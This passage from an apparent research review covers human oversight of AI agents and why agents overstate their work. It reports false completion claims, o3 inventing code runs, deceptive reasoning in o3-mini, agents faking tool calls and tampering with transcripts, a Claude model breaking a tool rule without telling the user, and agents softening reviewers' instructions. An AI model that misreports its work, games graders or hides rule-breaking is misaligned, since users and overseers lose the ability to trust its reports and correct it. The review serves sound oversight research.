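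### Common ground between a user and an agent

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what an agent and its user need to tell each other. It starts from Clark and Brennan's theory of conversation, in which two people can communicate only if they have common ground, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. They build it in alternating steps, in which one person presents something and the other shows that they have accepted it, often with just a nod. A user and an agent have to do this in text, which takes more effort. Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean that user and agent agree in practice on matters such as the current state of the world and what is likely to happen next. They don't claim that agents understand things as people do.

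They divide the difficulties into twelve questions. The A questions concern what the agent must convey to the user, the U questions what the user must convey to the agent, and the X questions apply in both directions. Most of the examples are hypothetical, but the one for A1 is real.

| | Question | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | What can the agent do? | ChatGPT plots simulated data instead of a public dataset, because its command line has no internet access |
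| A2 | What is it about to do? | It deletes old files that the user had meant to review first |
| A3 | What is it doing now? | It orders supplies from the cheapest shop, which can't ship until next month |
| A4 | Were there side effects? | It books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal |
| A5 | Did it achieve the goal? | It delivers a 100-page literature survey that the user can't easily verify |
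| U1 | What should it achieve? | It plans a business trip as a holiday |
| U2 | Which preferences should it respect? | It puts private data in a shared document |
| U3 | What should it do differently next time? | It fixes the bug that the user pointed out and breaks the sorting |
| X1 | How can the user verify its behaviour? | Its bug fix is so convoluted that reviewing it takes too long |
| X2 | How can it behave consistently? | It fetches the data for a chart on one run and makes the data up on the next |
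| X3 | How much detail should it give? | It asks about tone and length for every routine email |
| X4 | Which past interactions matter? | It has years of a scholar's papers and notes to draw on and must pick out the relevant ones |

False claims that a task is done fall under A5, and the wallet and monitoring cases at OpenAI fall under A4. A2 and A3 are about timing, since an answer to either is useful only while the user can still step in. Some of the questions conflict, such as X1 and X3, because the more evidence an agent supplies for the user to verify its work, the more the user has to read. In one of the invented cases, an agent that manages social media accounts reports every draft, schedule change and trend. Among dozens of updates, the user misses the one saying that a post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event, and the post causes a backlash. If the user reads ten of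 forty updates at random, the chance of seeing the important one is 25%.

The framework sets out questions, which Bansal and colleagues support with examples and earlier literature, not measurements. Later work has addressed some of these questions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes deciding which actions need close monitoring based on how much harm a failure could do, how easily someone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent has by design. It treats payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) addresses part of the problem with AgentMonBench, a test of whether monitoring software can find the consequential choices that an agent made without raising them with the user, including assumptions it made because the request was incomplete. The software must also point to evidence that the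 user can check.

Pilots met a version of this problem in February 1985, when an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust without explicitly warning the crew how much it was correcting, and they missed the signs on their instruments. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled and dived about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 1983 onwards on how automation turns people into supervisors of work they no longer practise. The more reliable the automation is, the less closely they monitor it, and when it fails, they have more trouble understanding the system's state.

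### People who check and still miss the error

Readers read too much into some true messages, such as "All checks passed." Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants hadn't been misled about what a pass meant.

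Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 65 of the 71 they did more than run the required checks, so laziness doesn't explain the 43 failures. The extra checks were often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, since the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 attempts participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and did not see what it meant.

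High confidence did not mean that participants had caught the defect. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. Seeing an obvious failure may have made them more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence that one success is enough to restore trust.

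Longer records of the agent's work don't necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI shows the user its plan, a description of each action, summaries along the way and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, including working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

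Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants found the record wordy and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point "it's hard for me to go back". Another saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

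### Approving without looking

Many agents ask the user to approve an action while the user can still refuse, but the request often gives too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products just ask "Allow this action?" and that most of the prompts users see show a raw command on a single line. A technical user can judge some of these commands, but not all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Among 290 reports of agents mishandling files, it found 105 in which the user's review was part of the problem. Automatic approval played a role in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. Some of these users had switched the prompts off to avoid hundreds of them per session.

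Frequent prompts also lead to the confirmation fatigue Willison describes, or approval fatigue, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. It found that 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. How carefully developers read code is therefore a poor guide to how they treat permission requests.

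Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much developers used agents. Only 20% of the whole sample logged or audited what their agents did. These figures are self-reported and probably understate how careless developers are.

Usage data also suggest that users may approve permission prompts without much scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence, because a careful user would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users may reject plans more often because a plan gives them something to disagree with, although they can also reject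 a sound plan simply because they prefer another.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment that measures inattention more directly. Each of 1,053 professional testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue explains that drop, but it can't account for all the missed commands, because testers let about 83% of them through even early in a session.

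Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

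### What different interfaces achieve

Researchers have tried giving people better material to review and involving them earlier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested better material in their second and third studies. They wrote three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used each kind to judge whether finished answers were right. The researchers then built the checklist into the full record and compared this version with the record alone in a study of twelve new participants.

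*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people that varied how much users took part in an agent's planning and in its step-by-step execution. The study used six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a spreadsheet agent whose users can inspect and redirect each step.

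| Design | Participants | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 | Judged 39% of wrong answers correctly; 6.5 minutes per task |
| Text with linked evidence (same study) | 12 | 52%; 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions (same study) | 12 | 65%; 8.7 minutes |
| Checklist inside the full record, against the record alone (third study) | 12 | 77% of all judgments right, against 73%; confidence when missing an error 4.8 out of 7, against 3.6 |
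| User involvement in plans and execution (He and colleagues) | 248 | Helped to repair faulty plans and steps; did not align trust with actual correctness; high mental load |
| Control over each spreadsheet step (*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*) | 16 | Users found errors that a review afterwards would have missed |
| Approval of each command (Anthropic) | 1,053 | Refused 13.6% of dangerous commands |

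The studies are too small to support firm conclusions. The three summaries came with different tasks, so some of the gap between 39% and 65% may reflect easier errors. In the third study, the difference between 77% and 73% is two correct judgments out of 48.

The results bear on the objection that more detailed reports can make people less attentive. People who accepted a wrong answer in the second study often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the third, the checklist made people more confident in the errors they missed. The designers had filled it in from the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick beside that requirement. He et al. also suspect that plausible plans led people to trust agents that were wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide on permissions,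 warns that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier.

But the objection applies to some kinds of detail more than others. A flowchart mostly shows steps that went as expected, which reassures the reader. Participants found errors by using a list of assumptions, which showed where the agent could have chosen differently. One praised the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. The usable message about the customer records similarly focuses on the 200 missing customers and the unchecked contents, and leaves out most of what went well.

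There is less evidence about timing. Bansal and colleagues suggest real-time updates and summaries, but they did not test whether progress displays help users step in. One person found the aquarium's residency assumption through Magentic-UI's live view, but only by luck. Asking for approval only before irreversible steps seems sensible, though none of these experiments compared it with asking before every step. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Rarer prompts should reduce fatigue, but the 17% refusal rate early in a session suggests that people would still approve many dangerous actions unless the prompts also became clearer. For the command `python3 setup.py`, that would mean stating what the script will do, for example that it will delete 340 files that have no backup.

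## Why do agents overstate what they have done?

The leading explanation for overclaims is that training can reward them. To train an agent, a developer has it attempt many tasks and scores each attempt with a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person. The grader often can't check everything, so if reports that look complete earn high scores, the agent learns to write reports that look complete. The evidence for this explanation is fairly good but mostly indirect. Other false reports occur simply because the agent lost, or never received, the information it needed to write a true one.

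### How a grader can reward a false report

Suppose an agent in training has to search 50 contracts for clauses that let a supplier raise its prices. It reads 30, finds two such clauses and stops. It can report that 20 contracts remain unread or that it reviewed all 50. The grader reads the report and confirms that the two clauses exist. Checking how many contracts the agent read would mean going through its tool calls, which takes longer and may not be possible. The grader therefore bases its score on the report and the two clauses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

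Some invented scores show when the false report pays. An honest account of partial work earns 0.4. A false claim of complete work earns 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability $q$. The false claim earns $1-q$ on average, so it beats honesty when

$$1-q>0.4,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q<0.6.$$

If the grader catches one false claim in five, overclaiming scores 0.8 on average, twice the 0.4 for an honest report. If it catches half, overclaiming still averages 0.5. Training makes the higher-scoring kind of report more common, even if the model never calculates any of this or intends to deceive anyone.

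The size of the incentive also depends on how often the agent falls short. Let $s$ be the chance that it finishes a task. Compare an agent that reports honestly with one that does the same work but always claims success. Both earn 1 when they finish, so they differ only on the remaining tasks, and always claiming success earns more by an average of

$$(1-s)(0.6-q).$$

With $q=0.2$, that advantage is 0.28 per task if the agent finishes 30% of its tasks, but only 0.008 if it finishes 98%. Training is therefore likely to teach overclaiming fastest on hard tasks with lenient graders. Smyth and colleagues make a similar argument: as a task gets harder or more tedious, doing it takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little. They note that this fits METR's finding that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks.

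Training often gives an entire attempt one score at the end. If an attempt contains forty good steps and one false sentence, a high score reinforces the false sentence along with the good steps. A grader that reads the full transcript can catch the false sentence more easily, but the problem remains if the grader still gives only one score.

### What happened with o3

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by Transluce in April 2025, describes the best-known case. A reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release told users it had run code when it had no tool for running any. In one conversation it said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged such claims, it often defended them with more invented details.

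Transluce suggested several possible causes. One was training that rewards correct answers and gives no credit for admitting that a problem is too hard. Another was that the software removed o3's private reasoning from its input between turns. When a user asked how o3 had reached an earlier answer, the model could no longer see that reasoning, so it had to admit this or make something up.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) stated that reasoning models may learn during training to lie about completing a task to get a high reward. To test for this, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In a sample chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI classed 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses as deceptive. According to Smyth and colleagues,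 the GPT-5 system card attributes the problem more specifically to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

OpenAI could inspect the graders, so it was in a good position to know. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the graders.

Halstead and Westover found related behaviour in o3-mini, a smaller model. They gave it code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written, because the correctness of the answer mattered. On some difficult requests like this, the model's reasoning text often showed that it was intentionally deceptive about how it had reached its answer. They argue that this could be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written rules before it answers. If the grader sees only the answer, the highest-scoring response may be one that falsely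 claims to have followed the procedure. They also propose other hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them.

#### Graders who are people

Human graders have similar weaknesses. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers people would rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Smyth and colleagues draw on three studies of how this method goes wrong.

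*Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that an assertive tone could make answers seem more factual without making them so. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make a model better at convincing its evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. *When your AIs deceive you* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can inflate an evaluator's impression of success when the evaluator sees only part of what the model did. For example, an agent that hides error messages while installing software looks better to such an evaluator than one that leaves them visible.

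These results make the training account plausible, but they don't show that a particular agent overclaims because of a particular grader. Smyth and colleagues say that testing this was beyond the scope of their work, and outside researchers generally lack access to the training records they would need.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

The training account has two versions. One is specification gaming, in which the agent satisfies the grader's criterion without doing what the developer wanted. For example, the contract reviewer's grader was meant to reward complete reviews but rewarded convincing claims that a review was complete. A model trained this way learns to make false reports because they score higher.

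In goal misgeneralisation, training never rewards a false report. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes, then $s=1$ in the formula above, and the difference between honest reporting and always claiming success is zero, however strict the grader is. An agent that has learned "do the work and report what happened" behaves exactly like one that has learned "end by saying that the work is complete". The two behave differently only after release, when someone gives them a task they can't finish, such as checking 240 proofs.

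A developer could tell these explanations apart by searching the training records for attempts in which the agent fell short but claimed success. If there are many, and they scored higher than honest reports on the same tasks, the agent probably learned to overstate its work by gaming the grader. If there are almost none, goal misgeneralisation is more likely.

The developer could get stronger evidence by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the ordinary grader and one with a grader that checks each claim against the tool calls. If the model was gaming the grader, the second copy should overclaim less. If the cause is goal misgeneralisation, the stricter grader should make little difference, because the training tasks contain no false claims for it to catch. The developer would first have to add harder tasks on which the model does make false claims.

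There is some direct evidence that agents respond to what they expect a scorer to examine. In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tested ways of tampering with them. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. This is specification gaming in an evaluation, and we can't tell from it which training tasks, if any, taught the agents to do it. Most agents that overstate a file review also do nothing this elaborate.

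Both explanations can be true of the same model. A developer may use a lenient grader for research reports, where the agent often falls short, and file-handling tasks so easy that it almost never fails.

### What changes when deception would help the agent

If agents learn to claim success where it pays and nobody checks, they should misreport more often when a task offers a reward for success or little chance of detection. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, published in October 2026, tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, tools and materials. One has routine instructions, while the other adds one of four conditions:

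- pressure, such as an editor's warning that a missed deadline means failure and possibly replacement
- an incentive, such as a ranking or a reward for good results
- an opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether attachments are complete and trusts the agent's word for the rest
- a conflict, such as a department that wants an accurate claim assessment but also wants its original conclusion left alone.

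The agents learned the relevant facts from the task materials or from tool results. Some tools were designed to fail, always with an explicit error message. Claude Fable 5 then judged whether the agent's statements or actions misrepresented those facts. Its verdicts matched the combined view of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. The table gives the percentage of deceptive runs under neutral instructions, then under the added conditions.

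| Model | Using tools and reporting results | Coding | Long tasks with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1 → 78.4 | 7.2 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 4.5 → 45.5 | 11.1 → 27.3 | 5.5 → 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 → 66.6 | 13.2 → 28.0 | 54.7 → 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1 → 36.2 | 22.2 → 68.1 | 53.1 → 78.6 |
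| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |
| Average | 9.8 → 51.3 | 9.7 → 37.3 | 31.3 → 87.0 |

Every deception rate rose under the added conditions, by an average of 42 percentage points. A low rate under neutral instructions poorly predicted the rate under the added conditions. Grok 4.5, for example, went from deceiving in 3.1% of the long tasks to deceiving in nearly all of them.

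In the tool tasks, incentives had the strongest effect on eight of the nine models and pressure had the weakest effect on seven, so pressure does not appear to be the main reason models make false claims there. The lower average rate in coding fits the training account, because a test suite can catch a false claim about code more easily than a reader can catch one about a medical review. This explanation is the researchers' guess, and it does not fit the two large Claude models, which had higher rates in coding than in the tool tasks.

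Deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3% when Xu and colleagues added pressure, conflict and opportunity to an incentive in tool tasks for Claude Opus 5, and outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The model often wrote safety warnings in these runs, so it may have detected an obvious attempt to push it into wrongdoing, whereas an ordinary request with one bonus attached looks more like everyday work.

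These results don't establish how the models learned the behaviour. The conflict condition is also partly an order, so an agent that preserves a department's original conclusion may be obeying the department. A model that misreports more when the prompt mentions a reward could have learned this from human writing, where many people do the same. The neutral runs, which gave models no added reason to deceive, are perhaps more relevant to ordinary use. In those runs, models misrepresented the facts in about 10% of the tool and coding tasks and 31% of the long ones.

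### Do current models seek apparent success?

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that overclaiming is one symptom of a general tendency in current models to make their work look successful, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking". The same tendency would explain why models skip the awkward parts of a task, relax its requirements, choose tests that are sure to pass, and rarely report unprompted that they may have done a poor job. He suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training.

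His evidence is his own experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran its operations so that a user could interrupt them. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors.

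Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to a jumble of habits that scored well in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the models are plotting anything. He also admits that his use is unusual, because he gives agents very hard tasks and often leaves them to run for a long time without supervision. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to have less trouble.

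Many people disagree with him, especially at AI companies. They think current models are well aligned, meaning that the models try to do what they are supposed to do. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that apparent misbehaviour often reflects unclear instructions. In one experiment it discusses, a model could trade on inside information. The rate of such trading fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. On this reading, the model had been trying to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and did what people wanted once the instructions were clear, and a more capable model should need less explanation.

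That argument works better for insider trading than for false reports, because a user who asks for a review of 100 files clearly expects a true report. Clear instructions help, but in tests by Guo and colleagues, agents explicitly told to report problems still concealed many failures. Greenblatt also found that Opus 4.5 got around explicit instructions to finish its work, for example by citing time limits that didn't exist.

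#### How much limited ability explains

Another reply is that many of these models are trying but aren't capable enough. A weak programmer may sincerely believe that a broken program works, and a model that loses track of a long task may think it has finished. Greenblatt accepts that he often can't tell the two explanations apart, and that both probably contributed in the program conversion.

DecepEval gives the reply some support. In its tool tasks, more capable models generally deceived less under the added conditions, though they also have fewer failures to misreport.

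Limited ability probably explains much of why agents fall short, but less of why they don't disclose it. More capable agents don't seem to be more candid about the failures that remain. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues found that capability within either family didn't affect how often an incomplete review was misleading. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), an older test that measures honesty separately from accuracy, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. In DecepEval's coding tasks, more capable models deceived slightly more, if anything.

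If the ability explanation is right, overstatement is harder to catch than deliberate concealment, because a model can reveal a gap it knows about when someone asks. A model that can't tell good work from bad will still report that everything is fine, and a user who can't judge the work either will have no way to discover the problem.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year (by April 2027), on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He expects it to last longest on tasks where experts disagree about what good work looks like. The overclaim rates that Smyth and colleagues measured in newer models suggest that the problem had not gone away by September 2026, although their tasks differ from his.

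### Does the model know that its report is false?

When Greenblatt asked an agent, "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically answered at once that it hadn't. The agent that set up the computers also acknowledged the script's errors when he asked. The information was therefore available, but the model may not have taken it into account when it wrote the first report, since it may have formed that judgment only when he asked. When Opus 4.5 later said that it had been looking for an excuse to stop, Greenblatt treated this as little better than another model's opinion of the same transcript.

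A model can read evidence that contradicts its report without noticing the contradiction. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a mathematical proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model had rewritten the faulty step in its usual, correct form without mentioning the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory instead of checking the one on the page. The model may well have "believed" its false report.

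The strongest public evidence that a model knew its report was false is reasoning text that contradicts the report, as in the o3-mini cases. Such text isn't always available or reliable. Researchers have also looked for signs of deception in models' internal activity, which can sometimes provide evidence that the text does not. Admissions are limited too, because a model trained to confess its faults can't confess one it doesn't recognise, as *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* notes about OpenAI's work on confessions.

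An overclaim rate therefore combines knowing falsehoods with honest mistakes, and nobody has measured the share of each.

### Information lost in long runs and between sessions

An agent can report only what it still has in its input, its notes or files it can reopen. If it skipped 20 contracts in the first hour of a long run and its summary of that hour says "contracts reviewed, two clauses found", the final report will probably repeat that claim without any intent to deceive. The same problem looks deliberate in the summaries where GPT-5.6 Sol told itself to conceal mistakes, but a careless summary is enough to cause it.

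The limit on how much text a model can take in may also affect its behaviour before it has to summarize anything. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task finished just before it ran out of space. He suspects that running out of space was risky during training, perhaps because older harnesses handled it badly and the attempt failed. Opus 4.6 had room for a million tokens but tended to stop early at perhaps 500,000 to 700,000, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Neither model's report mentioned that it had rushed. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short tasks stopped too soon even when they had time to continue, which also suggests that the limit is not the only cause.

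When a new session takes over, it often has only the files and the previous session's account of them. Greenblatt once had several agents work in parallel on a task with a numerical score, then had another agent merge their approaches. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating. The merging agent's summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to work this out but didn't point it out, and Greenblatt wasted time combining and tuning the results. When he asked, the agent immediately said that there had been cheating.

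A misleading write-up can also fool an agent assigned to check the work. In Greenblatt's experience, reviewing agents sometimes believed a confident write-up that overstated what a project had achieved, occasionally even when he had told them what kind of cheating to look for. The next agent then builds on the mistaken review as well as the write-up.

Caveats are easy to lose in this process. If each handoff preserves a given caveat 80% of the time, the caveat has a $0.8^4\approx 41\%$ chance of surviving four handoffs. In the audio case from Yang and colleagues, a "might" disappeared after only one handoff.

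### Reports that come from subagents

An agent that delegates work may not check what its subagents report. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

Delegation could nevertheless make reports more accurate, because several agents can read more files than one. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 runs, with six models each carrying out the five OverclaimBench reviews 20 times under each of two instructions. They told the agent either to use subagents for substantive parts of the work and combine their findings, or to do everything itself. The tasks were otherwise identical, and every agent followed its instruction.

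| | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Explicit overclaims, share of incomplete reviews | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

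Subagents clearly improved the work of all six models, which touched more files, read more lines and reported more defects. A user would also receive fewer misleading reports overall, since fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so, and honest admissions fell from 66 to 12.

With subagents, the misleading share of the Claude models' incomplete reviews rose from about 65% to 88%. For the GPT models, it was already above 90% without subagents and stayed there. Across all six models, explicit overclaims fell from 207 to 98, while reports that simply didn't mention the gap rose from 69 to 85. This would make sense if the main agent often didn't know what its subagents had skipped and so left it out of the summary.

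The experiment can't confirm that explanation. Researchers would need to see in the transcripts what each subagent told the main agent, to tell whether the subagent hid a gap or admitted it and the main agent left that out. The incomplete reviews in the two groups also aren't quite comparable. With subagents, agents touched over 97% of files on average, so many of their incomplete reviews may have missed only a few of the 519 files. A gap that small is easier to overlook, and more excusable to leave unreported, than a gap of 300 files.

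#### Failures between agents in the MAST taxonomy

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. It is drawn from the transcripts of multi-agent systems such as ChatDev, in which agents play the roles of a software company's staff. MAST classifies failures of the system as a whole, and false reports are only one possible result, but several of its categories describe ways a final report could go wrong.

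| Failure in MAST | What happens | A possible effect on the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and goes back to an earlier state | It reports an old status as the current one |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that another needs and doesn't share it | The report leaves out a known problem |
| Ignored input from another agent | An agent disregards what a colleague told it | The report contradicts a warning in the transcript |
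| Premature termination | The agents stop before they have met the goal | The report presents partial work as finished |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | The report calls untested work complete |
| Incorrect verification | A check takes place but reaches the wrong conclusion | The report cites a check that proves nothing |

In one example of withheld information, an agent that handled a phone app knew what form of username the login required but didn't tell its supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask, and they kept failing to log in. The supervisor misunderstood the problem, which could have happened without either agent having a motive to deceive.

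In one case of weak verification, ChatDev wrote a chess program and its checking agent confirmed that the code compiled but didn't test it against the rules of chess, so the program passed review with faults in it. The systems in this research used models that are now old, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes. Greenblatt still saw a related problem in 2026. Agents sometimes gave the reviewers they started instructions that made the reviews much less critical.

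## What do developers require of their models' reports, and how do they test them?

Developers can examine evidence that outsiders rarely see, such as a model's attempts during training and the work it does inside the company. They also choose which tests to publish, and often use one of their own models as the judge. Anthropic's recent system cards show how this access and control can affect the results. Claude Opus 5 got perfect or near-perfect scores on three tests of careful work, but people who tried it before its release complained that it made confident claims and then took them back.

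### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude to match the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, shows more concretely what this means for reports, because it defines the failures that a judge looks for in transcripts:

- A false completion claim says that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't.
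- An important omission leaves out a fact that the user would clearly want to know.
- A failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour is an important omission about the model's own earlier use of tools.
- An input hallucination invents or seriously misrepresents the contents of a file, a tool result or one of the user's messages.

This list covers more than whether the agent finished the task. In the wallet case at OpenAI, the deployment worked, but the agent didn't say whose tokens it had used, which would count as a failure to disclose.

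Instructions for a particular tool can be more specific. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude's instructions were to tell the user and suggest alternatives if its web tools couldn't retrieve a page, and not to fetch pages by typing commands. A near-final version of Opus 5 fetched a page that way anyway and never told the user that it had broken the rule. In its reasoning text, the model called the instructions "unambiguous", then argued that they would be absurd if read that way, and finally concluded that they didn't apply. A clearer rule would probably not have helped, since the model had already understood this one.

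### The automated audit

Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit. An investigator model sets up a situation, plays the user and often makes up the tool results, while the model under test tries to do the task. In some sessions the tools are real and run on isolated computers. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including the four failures above.

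The audit of Opus 5 consisted of about 3,200 investigations based on about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Claude Mythos 5 was the judge. Opus 5 misled users about as often as, or less often than, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It improved most on intentional deception, important omissions and admitting its own bad or lazy behaviour. Sometimes it made these admissions in an overly dramatic or distracting way. Anthropic doesn't consider this harmful, but users still have to find the important information among the apologies.

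Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, followed on 1 September. In an audit of about 4,100 investigations, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models, misrepresented its inputs less often and was less sycophantic. Its scores for other ways of misleading users were broadly similar to those of recent models.

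These scores are useful for comparing models, but they can't tell a user how often to expect a false report. The judge scores almost every transcript on every kind of behaviour, including many transcripts in which a false completion claim could hardly arise. Suppose 160 of 3,200 investigations contain a task that the model can't finish, and it claims success in 80 of them. If each of those 80 scores 8 out of 10 for false completion claims and every other transcript scores 0, the average is

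$$\frac{80\times 8}{3200}=0.2.$$

A chart would show 0.2 out of 10 for a model that misreported half of its failures. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret.

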